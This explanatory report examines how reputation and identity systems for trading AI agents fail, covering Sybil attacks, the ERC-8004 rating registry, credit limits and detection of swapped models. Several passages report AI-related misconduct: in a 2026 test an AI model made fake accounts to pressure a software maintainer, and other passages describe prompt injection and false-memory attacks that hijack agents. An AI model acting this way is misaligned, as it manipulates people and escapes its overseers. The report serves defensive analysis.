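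Later in February 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* reported another 40 malicious skills from two accounts. ClawHub had begun scanning uploads for malware, so these skills contained none and told users to install a program from a fake website. The program contacted the same server as before. The researchers described the skills as a new round of an ongoing campaign, but could not tell whether one attacker ran both accounts or two attackers shared the server.

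Sometimes an attacker can start again without a new account. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill called "clawhub" that ClawHub removed on 3 February after 7,743 downloads. Later that day Snyk found it back under the name "clawdhub1", apparently from the same user. The new listing had nearly 100 installations when Snyk published its warning the next day. The attacker lost a popular listing but began finding new victims in less than a day.

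ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* describes publisher bans as applying to accounts. In May 2026 another account published two skills that used the same trick as the February campaign but different malware. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that ClawHub's automatic checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other. ClawHub banned the account after Unit 42 reported it. Unit 42 did not establish whether the same people were responsible for both the February and May skills. Other new malicious skills were still using the February campaign's server more than three months after researchers first exposed it, but the May skills used a new server, so
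investigators could not use the server to link their publisher to the earlier accounts.

All these cases involve tools that people install, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that trade with each other. But they show that a ban achieves little when a new account is almost free and users will install software from publishers they know nothing about.

### What distrust costs honest newcomers

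The loss of 5 per cent leaves out people who never join, because Friedman and Resnick's model assumes that the same number of newcomers arrives each period however badly the others treat them. Real newcomers can stay away if they expect to be treated badly. Friedman and Resnick describe a support group for parents of premature babies, which an impostor deceived for months. Afterwards the members agreed to provide information so that a coordinator could check that they were really parents. The atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers, though nobody can count how many genuine parents never applied.

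In a market, dues are hardest on sellers whose work is expensive to do well. A new agent that spends $20 on a forecast can sell it for $35 and still make a profit. But if an honest forecast costs $40, an operator saves $40 by delivering filler, and the discount needed to deter that rises from $25 to $50. An honest newcomer then has to sell its forecasts for $10, losing $30 on each job in the first quarter. It needs another quarter and a half of similar sales at full price to recover. A small operator without savings may run out of money before then, even if its forecasts are better than anyone else's.

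Established sellers benefit from dues for newcomers, which protect them from competitors as well as from cheats, so they have little reason to ask for lower dues once the risk has fallen. A well-known company can also release a new agent under its own name, and customers may trust it from the first day, while a start-up with an equally good agent has to offer a discount. This is partly fair, since the company would damage a valuable name if its agent cheated. But it means free names can help large companies, even though they appear to make the market easier to enter.

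A discount at least benefits the customers who take a chance on a newcomer. Limiting how many jobs a new agent may accept gives them nothing and prevents trade that both sides wanted, so Friedman and Resnick's result counts against such limits. But a limit has one advantage that their model leaves out, because in it a cheat meets only one victim at a time. If an agent can supply a hundred customers with filler before the first one complains, a limit of five spares the other 95, even when the operator doesn't care about its future. However, the limit applies to each name, so an operator with twenty new names can still reach all hundred.

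## Fake agents that rate each other

An operator with twenty names can also use them to rate its own agents. Suppose two customers of the data-analysis agent were satisfied and eight complained of filler, which gives it a beta score of 0.25. The operator opens 11 more accounts, buys a forecast with each and leaves 11 good ratings. The score rises to 0.61, just above the 0.60 at which the grocery chain will buy. The purchases cost almost nothing, because the operator is paying itself.

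The same accounts can smear a competitor. An honest agent with 20 good ratings and no bad ones has a beta score of 0.95, and 14 false complaints lower it to 0.58. Fake accounts can also pressure people, as the complainers on the XZ Utils mailing list probably did. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model made fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones. Some methods for improving ratings are vulnerable to this. A registry that pays $1 whenever two customers' reports match would pay the fake customers every time. Giving more weight to reputable raters helps at first, but once a few of the fake accounts have earned real ratings, they can praise the others.

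### Why tests cannot tell accounts apart

To stop this, a registry would have to find out that the 11 accounts belong to one operator. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* that this is practically impossible in a large network without a trusted authority. A computer sees only the messages that other participants send it. If no authority vouches for a participant, the computer can either test that participant itself or rely on others it has already accepted.

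A test can show that two accounts belong to different parties only if one party could not pass it twice. The registry might send every account a puzzle that takes a minute of computing to solve, and require all the answers within a minute. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest agent, so an attacker with a thousand times that agent's computing power can pass as a thousand agents.

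Every account must also take the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzle for each account in turn, and create as many accounts as it has time for. A market that admits new agents every day cannot test them all at once. Storage is a partial exception, because the registry can make each account store a large file and keep requesting random pieces of it. But then honest agents must give up most of their storage space to the test.

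Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it. An attacker with the computing power of 11 minimal agents can get ten accounts past the test, and those ten can vouch for any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different name to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest members, it can get ten members to vouch for each of 100 names.

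According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate Sybil attacks. The survey adds that he gave no method for ensuring the authority issues only one identity to each party.

Charging money can still make the attack unprofitable, because the operator can't reuse a fee the way it can reuse a computer to solve more puzzles. In the forecast example, the operator needs 11 fake ratings to win a sale of filler worth $60. At $5.50 per rating, those would cost $60.50, so the operator would lose money if they won it only one sale. Honest customers would have to pay the same charge, though, and many would stop leaving ratings.

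### Why a score for everyone can be copied

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful symmetric reputation formula can make fake ratings harmless. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the parties are. Symmetric formulas are common, and include average star ratings and eBay's net score.

In the proof, an attacker copies the whole market. Suppose there are 100 agents and the attacker has the worst score. It creates 100 fake agents, one for each real agent, and has them rate each other exactly as the real agents did. If the best seller has good ratings from 40 customers, its double has the same ratings from those customers' doubles.

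The market now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give each agent the same score as its double. The attacker owns the top-ranked seller's double and has therefore moved from last place to a tie for first. The same attack works whenever a symmetric function gives two agents different scores. A symmetric function can resist it only by giving everyone the same score, which is useless to a buyer.

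An attacker would rarely need to copy everything, as the 11 fake ratings show. A registry could check the dates, since the copied ratings are newer than the originals, but this helps less as the copies age.

Measuring reputation from one party's own viewpoint avoids the problem. Suppose the pharmacies judge a seller by starting from the parties they trust. They trust the grocery chain, which trusts the seller. The copied market contains a fake pharmacy that trusts a fake grocery chain, but the real pharmacies have never dealt with either. No path of trust leads from the real pharmacies into the copy, so everyone in it scores zero. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers also break the symmetry between the real market and its copy.

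One such measure is maximum flow, which treats trust like water running through pipes of limited width. If the pharmacies trust the grocery chain up to 5 units, and the chain trusts the seller up to 3, the seller's score is 3. A thousand fake customers can praise the seller without changing its score, because no trust flows from the pharmacies to them. If some of the trust reaches the seller through a competitor, the competitor can still lower the score by not passing that trust on.

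The drawback is that a seller no longer has a single score. Each buyer sees a different one. Buyers with few connections are often the ones who most need help, but they see a score of zero for almost every seller, including honest ones.

### A registry that anyone can write to

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing and rating AI agents on a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers maintain together. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. It has three registries:

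- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what it does and how to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Any account except those of the agent's registered owner and operators can rate an agent.
- The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who runs the same job again.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three, so buyers had only the ratings to judge agents by.

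| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
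| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service, and a listed service may not work. On Ethereum, more than half of the registrations had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but tens of thousands shared the same description of a trading agent.

An empty registration is not necessarily fraudulent. Some people reserve a name before building the agent, and some platforms register names in bulk for their users. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and transferred almost all of them to different addresses. Even so, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents a buyer could hire.

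### How the study identified fake reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs someone to send it currency for its first fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back to the account that first funded it, sometimes through several intermediate accounts. They flagged reviewers who shared a funding source, even if they were on different blockchains.

This is evidence of a connection, but not proof, because two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same cryptocurrency exchange can share a funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they do not mention excluding exchanges. They also had no list of known fakes to check the method against, and they describe the groups it finds as candidates. The method can also miss fakes, because an operator can fund each account from a different source.

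The reviewers' behaviour makes innocent explanations less likely for the largest groups. Twenty reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all those on BNB Smart Chain, and these covered only 312 agents. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. The main count leaves out funders of this kind, so it may well have missed this group.

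A separate check looked at reviewers' payments rather than at who funded whom. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but it is hard to believe that most of these ratings came from paying customers. The exact share of fake reviewers is uncertain, but the ratings are clearly a poor guide to what customers thought.

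Removing the flagged ratings left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings. Among agents that still had ratings, the typical score on Ethereum fell by 11 points, which suggests that the flagged reviewers had been inflating it. The drop was about 16 points for agents that listed a service, the ones a buyer might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, the typical score rose by 9 points. The large group of reviewers there mostly gave scores of 70, which looks more like automatic bulk rating than an operator praising its own agents.

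### The price of a forged rating

Forging a rating costs only the blockchain's fee. Where ratings used a 0-to-100 scale, one extra score of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. That cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Copying every rating on Base, as in Cheng and Friedman's proof, would cost about $330 at the median fee, excluding the cost of registering the copied agents.

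Ruining an agent's average with a false rating is just as cheap, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero.

Software that asks the ERC-8004 registry for a summary must state which reviewers to include, so a buyer can count only those it trusts. This is a simple way to measure reputation from the buyer's own viewpoint. The standard's designers did not intend buyers to rely on a plain average. They expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

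Attackers also had little to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received about 70 cents in total. The study did not examine whether any buyer lost money because of a forged rating. The figures show that an attack is easy and would become more worthwhile if buyers started relying on the scores when making larger payments.

### Repairing the registry

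Among other changes, Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, so that a single extreme score has little effect. An attacker would then have to supply more than half of an agent's ratings. This protects agents with thousands of honest customers, but the average rated agent on Base had only about four ratings, and an attacker could outnumber those with five forged ones for less than two cents.

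Another recommendation is to accept a rating only if it comes with evidence of a real transaction. The registry already has an optional field for proof of payment, but it doesn't check what reviewers enter there. On Base, reviewers flagged as Sybils wrote 92.6 per cent of the ratings that claimed such proof and the same share of the ratings with no evidence.

Checking the proof would make smears much more expensive. To leave 14 complaints about a competitor that charges $60 a forecast, an operator would have to spend $840. The check would do much less to prevent self-praise, because an operator that pays itself keeps the money.

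Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting each funder's influence and making influence cost more as the value controlled by a score rises. An operator could get around the limit by using more funders. To make influence cost more, the system could require reviewers to put up a stake, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating, but somebody would again have to decide who is right.

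In an earlier draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, scores had to lie between 0 and 100, and an agent had to sign an authorisation before a customer could rate it. The version that Xiong and colleagues measured had neither rule. The signature would have blocked smears from strangers, since an agent is unlikely to authorise them. It would not have prevented self-praise, because an operator can sign for its own fake customers, and the draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. It also let an agent turn away reviewers it did not want. Dropping the signature therefore let dissatisfied customers rate an agent without its permission, but it also let competitors smear it.

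The researchers reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal. In October 2026, five months after their data ended, *AgentValve* still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard with the same three registries. By then, people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain markets.

### Limiting what fake agents can take

Measuring trust from one's own viewpoint limits each fake agent's score, but not how much they can take in total. Suppose the pharmacies trust one malicious agent with up to $10, and it vouches for twenty fake ones. Each fake agent appears to deserve $10, so the pharmacies could lose $200 by paying them all. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks in which agents do work for each other, and proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

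*AgentValve* deals with the problem by limiting payments directly. Each agent extends some credit to agents it trusts, meaning permission to put money at risk, not a loan. A buyer can pay a seller only if unused credit connects them, directly or through other agents, and each payment ties up the credit along its route.

Suppose A and C are honest and B is malicious. A and C each extend $10 of credit to B, and A also extends $10 to C. B creates four fake agents and declares $1,000 of credit between each pair of its own identities.

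1. A pays $10 to the first fake agent. The payment's route runs from A to B to the fake, and uses up A's credit to B.
2. A pays $10 to the second fake agent. The direct route is full, so this payment goes through C and uses up C's credit to B.
3. A tries to pay the third fake agent. No credit from an honest agent to B is left, so the system refuses the payment.

A has lost $20, all the credit that honest agents had extended to B. The fake agents' $1,000 credits make no difference, because every route to them first passes from an honest agent to B. If A had instead trusted each fake agent with $20 because of its score, it could have lost $80. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fakes under the two score-based rules but stayed the same under AgentValve.

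If the buyer, A, complains, the $20 of credit disappears for good. If A reports being satisfied, the credit becomes available again, and A's direct credit to that seller grows by the amount A paid. If A gives no feedback before a deadline, the credit becomes available again, but A's direct credit does not grow.

The limit therefore applies to what honest agents could lose at one time, not to their total losses over the years. If A doesn't notice that a forecast was bad until after the deadline, B can use the same credit to cheat A again. Waiting three months for sales figures would require a very long deadline, which would tie up credit. A cheat can also earn more credit before stealing. After ten satisfactory jobs at $10 each, A's direct credit to B has grown from $10 to $110, and B can take all of it at once.

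Malicious buyers could use false complaints to destroy credit between honest agents, but only through credit they have earned by paying honest agents. If routes can have at most four links, every $10 they pay to honest agents lets them destroy at most $30 of credit. This makes a smear expensive, but a determined competitor may still find it worthwhile, especially if it gets a refund or useful work for its money.

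New sellers can join by paying a nonrefundable fee, and a few agents that the system's designers trust from the start give them credit equal to that fee. An attacker who creates more fake sellers gets no extra credit without paying for it. This is consistent with Douceur's argument, because the system depends on both a real cost and a small group that everyone has to trust.

It is less clear whether honest agents could do enough business this way. The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried to send payments of up to about $12 between randomly chosen pairs. For 44 per cent of the payments, there was not enough credit between the two parties by any route. Even with the loosest limits tested on the length and number of routes, only half of the payments went through. Almost all payments went through in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with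 many more connections.

Processing the simplest payment would cost between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, a lot for an agent that sells answers for a few cents each. The prototype has run only on a local test network, so no one knows yet whether operators would extend enough credit to strangers to make it useful.

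## When the agent behind a name changes

Even honest ratings from real customers may describe a system that no longer exists. The data-analysis agent's operator can replace the model overnight with one that costs a tenth as much to run, and the agent keeps its six thousand good ratings.

An agent can change without any action by its operator, because many operators rent their models from another company, which can alter them without notice. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its models' answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone noticed. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for one Mistral model with an entirely different model, and recorded the switch in its public changelog.

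Editing an agent's prompt can matter as much as replacing its model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached people using the chatbot Grok on X. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

New tools and memories change what an agent can do and what it believes. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2 per cent success, using only ordinary queries. An outsider can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. A well-rated agent is a good target because others are more likely to act on its messages.

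An operator can also run many copies of an agent under one name. If the copies are identical, their shared record grows quickly and describes all of them. But suppose an attacker corrupts the memory of one of a hundred copies, which then returns only filler. After 10,000 jobs the shared beta score is still 0.99, although every customer sent to the bad copy gets a useless forecast. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, so the first legal problem after any harm is to work out which AI caused it.

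### The case against rating agents at all

Hu and colleagues conclude that language-model agents cannot support a reputation. They draw eight conditions for a working reputation from economics, biology and computer science, and argue that four features of agents undermine them:

- **Replaceable parts.** No single part settles whether this is still the same agent.
- **A fluid persona.** The character an agent presents comes from its training and instructions. One experiment they cite made a model up to six times as toxic just by assigning it a persona.
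- **Detachable memory.** The model's weights stay fixed in use, and whatever else the agent remembers is in a store that someone can edit or wipe.
- **Easy copying.** An operator who deletes one copy can start an identical one in seconds.

| Condition | What it requires | Features that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings describe the party now trading | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
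| Costly identity | A cheat cannot cheaply start again | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Replaceable parts, fluid persona |
| Repeated dealings | The same party comes back | Replaceable parts, fluid persona |
| Observability | Others can see how the party behaves | Replaceable parts, fluid persona |
| Memory | The party and its community remember what happened | Detachable memory, easy copying |
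| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad rating hurts | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from the punishment | Detachable memory, easy copying |

The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states, with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never agreed on whether to hold each personality or the whole person responsible. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case, because a person with the disorder at least has one body.

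A "virtual jail" illustrates the problem of punishing an AI agent. If an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished, the agent may produce an apology and promise to reform, but clearing the context removes any effect of the punishment. Banning one copy doesn't remove the behaviour either, because the other copies still behave the same way. A rival may also train a new model on a trusted agent's answers to imitate it, then modify the new model and run it under another name.

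The two theorems behind this argument do not fully support its conclusion. Hu and colleagues write that cooperation collapses when names are free, but Friedman and Resnick found that it survives if newcomers pay dues, at a loss of about 5 per cent in the earlier example. Cheng and Friedman's proof covers only symmetric formulas, which give no party a special position, so it does not rule out scores that start from parties the buyer already trusts. Free names and easy copying therefore make reputation less efficient and less reliable, but not impossible.

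### Constraints in place of ratings

Hu and colleagues would rather restrict what agents can do than punish them afterwards. They propose a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its exact configuration, so that any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Software would also monitor the agent as it worked, and the system would automatically restrict, isolate or shut it down if its actions diverged from its declared behaviour.

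This could prevent a theft, which a bad rating would only record afterwards. But somebody has to specify the permitted behaviour, and a forecast that favours a drinks company breaks no obvious rule. Hu and colleagues also leave open how large a change must be to count, and they expect a contest between monitoring tools and agents built to evade them. The first part of the scheme still uses reputation, but attaches it to a configuration.

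They answer several objections. Models are becoming more stable, but only in persona, and operators can still swap their parts and copy them. Models that keep learning in use might remember a punishment, but their behaviour would also keep changing. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person, run two at once or restore an earlier version. They also deny that the comparison trivialises a disorder, because they are comparing problems of accountability, not experiences.

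Two further objections are that online reviews work for ordinary products and that companies have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues attribute the success of product reviews to stable goods and manufacturers' liability for defects. On companies, they reply that shareholders, executives and employees suffer when a company's reputation is damaged. They concede a good deal with this second reply, because an agent's operator can lose money in the same way.

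### When the operator's loss is enough

Klein and Leffler's theory requires only that the seller wants to protect future profits. Diners keep reading a restaurant's reviews after the cook leaves, because the owner who hires the next cook could still lose customers. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, where customers can identify the operator.

Reputational pressure works to some extent even when the operator didn't cause the change. An operator may lose customers because its supplier swapped the model, but that risk gives the operator a reason to test the supplier's models and protect its agent from hijacking. The pressure helps only if the operator can find the fault and afford to fix it.

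Long chains of delegation make reputation a weaker deterrent. Suppose the grocery chain's job passes from one agent to the next, and the last operator saves $20 by returning filler. Losing its customers would cost that operator $360 in future profit ($40 a period with a discount factor of 0.9). If blame has an even chance of passing back through each link, the expected loss is $22.50 with four links, just enough to deter filler, but only $11.25 with five, which is too little.

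Hu and colleagues expect that some agents will have no responsible human at all, such as agents created by other agents or left running after their owners lost interest. They cite programs on blockchains that already control their own wallets. Such a program can still lose income, but its conduct will not change unless its code responds to the loss.

The operator argument can fail much sooner if the operator is anonymous. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading models, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was written. Each service had an operator who profited, but customers had no easy way to find that person again.

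Arbel and colleagues would deal with this through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs run and humans own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that an A-corp's owners would have to disclose their identities, changes of ownership would be publicly recorded, and its assets could be legally seized. Hu and colleagues object that this restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable, though that may not matter to a buyer who wants a sound forecast or a refund.

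### Catching a swapped model

A seller that substitutes a smaller or compressed model can cut its computing costs while charging the same price, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Researchers have developed several ways to detect the substitution from a service's answers alone.

Zhang and colleagues used a tool called LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. They checked 24 endpoints (each a model offered by a particular service) at three shadow APIs, and 11 matched the wrong model. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5, but the answers looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled test with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints should have produced about one mismatch.

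Customers' ratings might not reveal such a swap. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two scored similarly on a set of graduate-level science questions, with 43 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 45 for the real GPT-4o-mini, but were further apart on competition mathematics, at 3 and 14. A model that passed the identity check could still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own service.

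Models differ in which answers they give most often when asked to pick a random number, letter or colour. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to check which model a relay is serving. Its test, DFA, asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those from a trusted source. An audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

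A more careful cheat would replace only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has the auditor run the claimed model and measure how improbable each answer is under that model. The method adjusts for differences in settings that affect every answer, then counts the answers that remain unusually improbable. It works only if the auditor has the model's weights and can run it.

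| Method | Type of swap | Honest services wrongly flagged | Swaps detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Every answer | 3% | 95% |
| Model equality testing, which compares two sets of answers statistically | Every answer | 4.7% | 81% |
| DFA, 250 requests | Every answer | 5% by design | Over 99% for four models tested closely |
| API-TAIL, 200 requests | One answer in ten | 6.9% at worst | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |

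Swaps to the previous release of the same model were the hardest for API-TAIL to detect. With one in ten answers replaced, it detected these swaps 33 per cent of the time on short answers and 69 per cent on longer ones when one company hosted the old release. When the old release ran on its developer's own platform, the method detected none of the swaps on longer answers, even with 400 requests. An operator that secretly keeps using the previous release is therefore less likely to be caught than one that switches to another company's model.

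Changes other than swaps can also trigger an alarm. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its instructions or settings. DFA almost always rejected DeepSeek Flash after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it raised an alarm in at most 31 per cent of audits after minor changes. These alarms are false if the customer only cares which model is running, but they are useful to a customer who wants to know whether the agent has changed.

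All these tests require knowing which model the seller claims to use, but monitoring for change requires only the service's own earlier answers. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the model's probabilities for the first word or word fragment of its reply. It found 37 suspected unannounced changes in just over four months. The 2026 study used prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a small alteration to the model shifts that split. It detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. On deliberately altered models, both methods scored 0.9 or slightly more on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither method can identify the kind of change.

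These methods are cheap when a question costs a fraction of a cent. If the data-analysis agent accepts only full jobs at $60, DFA's 250 requests would cost the grocery chain $15,000. A registry could ask operators for direct access to their models, but a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and send them to the original model. The registry also wouldn't detect changes to tools that the test questions don't require.

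### Selling a good name

A name can also change hands without any visible change to the agent. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. If customers cannot see ownership change, firms always trade names, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names.

In the forecast example, new agents must charge $35 for a forecast in their first quarter, while established ones charge $60. A good name is therefore worth $25 a forecast to an honest newcomer until it has built its own record, and the same to a cheat, who can sell filler for a quarter before complaints arrive. If the newcomer can make ten forecasts in that time and the cheat can send out a hundred, the cheat can afford to bid $2,500 for the name, and the newcomer only $250.

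The chance to sell a name can still keep its current owner honest. Suppose an operator is about to retire and has 100 forecasts left to deliver. Delivering filler instead of real forecasts would save it $2,000, and it has no future customers to lose. But if bad ratings would lower the price of its name by more than $2,000, it does better to do the work properly. In a later model, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis found that when names can be sold, owners close to retirement have as much reason to work hard as younger ones.

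This holds only if the sale price reflects the quality of the last jobs. Customers need three months to grade a forecast, so an operator that plans to sell its name in a week can deliver filler until then and still collect the full price. The buyer could protect itself by holding back part of the payment until the ratings arrive, but a buyer who plans to cheat customers and ruin the name has less reason to do so.

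Making sales public would warn customers. A blockchain registry already shows when an identity moves to another account, though not when someone sells the account's password. But Tadelis's later model implies that letting customers see sales can leave society worse off. If customers avoid recently sold names, those names sell for less, and retiring owners lose their reason to stay honest. Filipovich (2000) finds, in several models with a finite number of generations, that trade in names never improves outcomes and can make them worse. Being able to sell a name therefore encourages honesty only under fairly demanding conditions, and it protects the old owner's customers better than the new owner's.

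### What a record should describe

A registry has to decide whether to attach its ratings to the model, the exact configuration or the operator.

| Record attached to | What it predicts best | What it misses | Whom a bad record hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Faults common to all its users, such as a backdoor | Instructions, tools, memory and the operator's honesty | The developer and every operator using the model |
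| Configuration | How this exact version performs | Conduct after the next edit | The operator, until it edits the agent |
| Operator | Honesty and care over time | The skill of a new agent | The party that earned the money |

Most agent products use one of three families of models. If a record were attached to the model, one operator's fraud would therefore harm the reputations of thousands of honest operators, and the dishonest operator would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

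A record attached to the configuration describes the agent most accurately but leaves hardly any time to use it. Under the beta formula, a new configuration must complete seven flawless jobs to reach the 88 per cent that the grocery chain needs when a bad forecast would spoil food. Customers take three months to grade each job, so an operator that edits its agent every month never reaches that threshold. Memory changes with every job, so a strict rule would erase the record each time. It would also let a cheat escape a bad record by altering one word of the prompt, without taking a new name.

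A record attached to the operator survives edits to the agent and affects the operator's own reputation, which matters because the operator decides how to run the agent. But it can hide one bad agent among many good ones. If an operator has 99 simple agents that each complete 100 jobs well and a forecasting agent that fails half of its 100 jobs, the operator's score is above 0.99, while the forecasting agent's own score is 0.50.

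A registry could combine the two by keeping ratings for each version and starting every new version from the operator's past average. Suppose it gives that average the weight of ten jobs. If an operator's earlier versions succeeded 40 per cent of the time, its next version needs 41 flawless jobs for its rating to pass 88 per cent. An operator can no longer escape a bad record by editing the prompt, but the same agent under a new operator name needs only seven flawless jobs. The method therefore works only if operators cannot easily change their names.

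## Tying an agent to an identity that lasts

Instead of charging high entry fees to discourage operators from abandoning their agents' names, most proposals tie each agent to something its operator already has and may find hard to replace, such as a domain name, an online account, a registered company or a legal identity.

### How one agent checks another's name

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed service that builds on the domain name system (DNS), the directory that tells a browser which computer to contact for a name like example.com. The service relies on digital signatures, which an operator makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

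Suppose the operator of the data-analysis agent controls the domain forecasts.example.com. The operator sends a registration authority the domain, a version number, an address for reaching the agent, and a public key. The authority asks the operator to place a code in the domain's DNS records or on its web server, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Once the code appears, the authority issues a certificate for this version of the agent. It also obtains an ordinary website certificate for the domain, or accepts the operator's existing one, and enters the registration in a public log.

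When the grocery chain's purchasing agent connects, it can check four things:

1. **The key.** The data-analysis agent's server presents the website certificate and signs a fresh message with the private key. Someone who had only copied the certificate could not do this.
2. **The domain.** The purchasing agent looks up the domain's DNS records and compares the certificate's fingerprint there with the one it has just received. This works only if the domain's owner signs its DNS records.
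3. **The log.** Another DNS record leads to the agent's entry in the log. A short mathematical proof shows that the entry belongs there and that nobody has altered it. Even with a billion entries, the proof takes up less than a kilobyte.
4. **Revocation.** The purchasing agent looks for a later entry withdrawing this version, and checks the certificate issuer's list of revoked certificates. Courtney and colleagues want revoked version certificates to appear on such lists within five minutes.

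The chain might carry out only the first step for a cheap purchase and all four for an expensive one. Its own agent can also present a version certificate so that the seller knows who is calling.

If every step succeeds, the chain knows that whoever controls forecasts.example.com registered this version on a certain date and has not withdrawn it. The chain still can't tell whether the domain belongs to the company it has in mind. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a payment agent that must decide whether to send $50,000 to a supplier. A fraudster has registered a similar-looking domain and obtained a valid website certificate for it. The fraudster could register that domain with ANS too, because the minimum registration requires only control of a domain. The log would at least show that the registration was recent.

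The chain also does not show which software is running. Under the proposal, operators must register a new version whenever they change an agent, but monitors compare only the agent's DNS records and published descriptions with the log, so an operator could swap the model and keep the old version number. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, writes that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. The design does not yet support that claim, since Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is running to future work.

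A verified name is not evidence of good conduct, because a cheat can hold a valid certificate for years. Courtney and colleagues leave audits and ratings to other organisations, and Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* states that applications "still decide what a peer may do".

### Whether the record follows the operator

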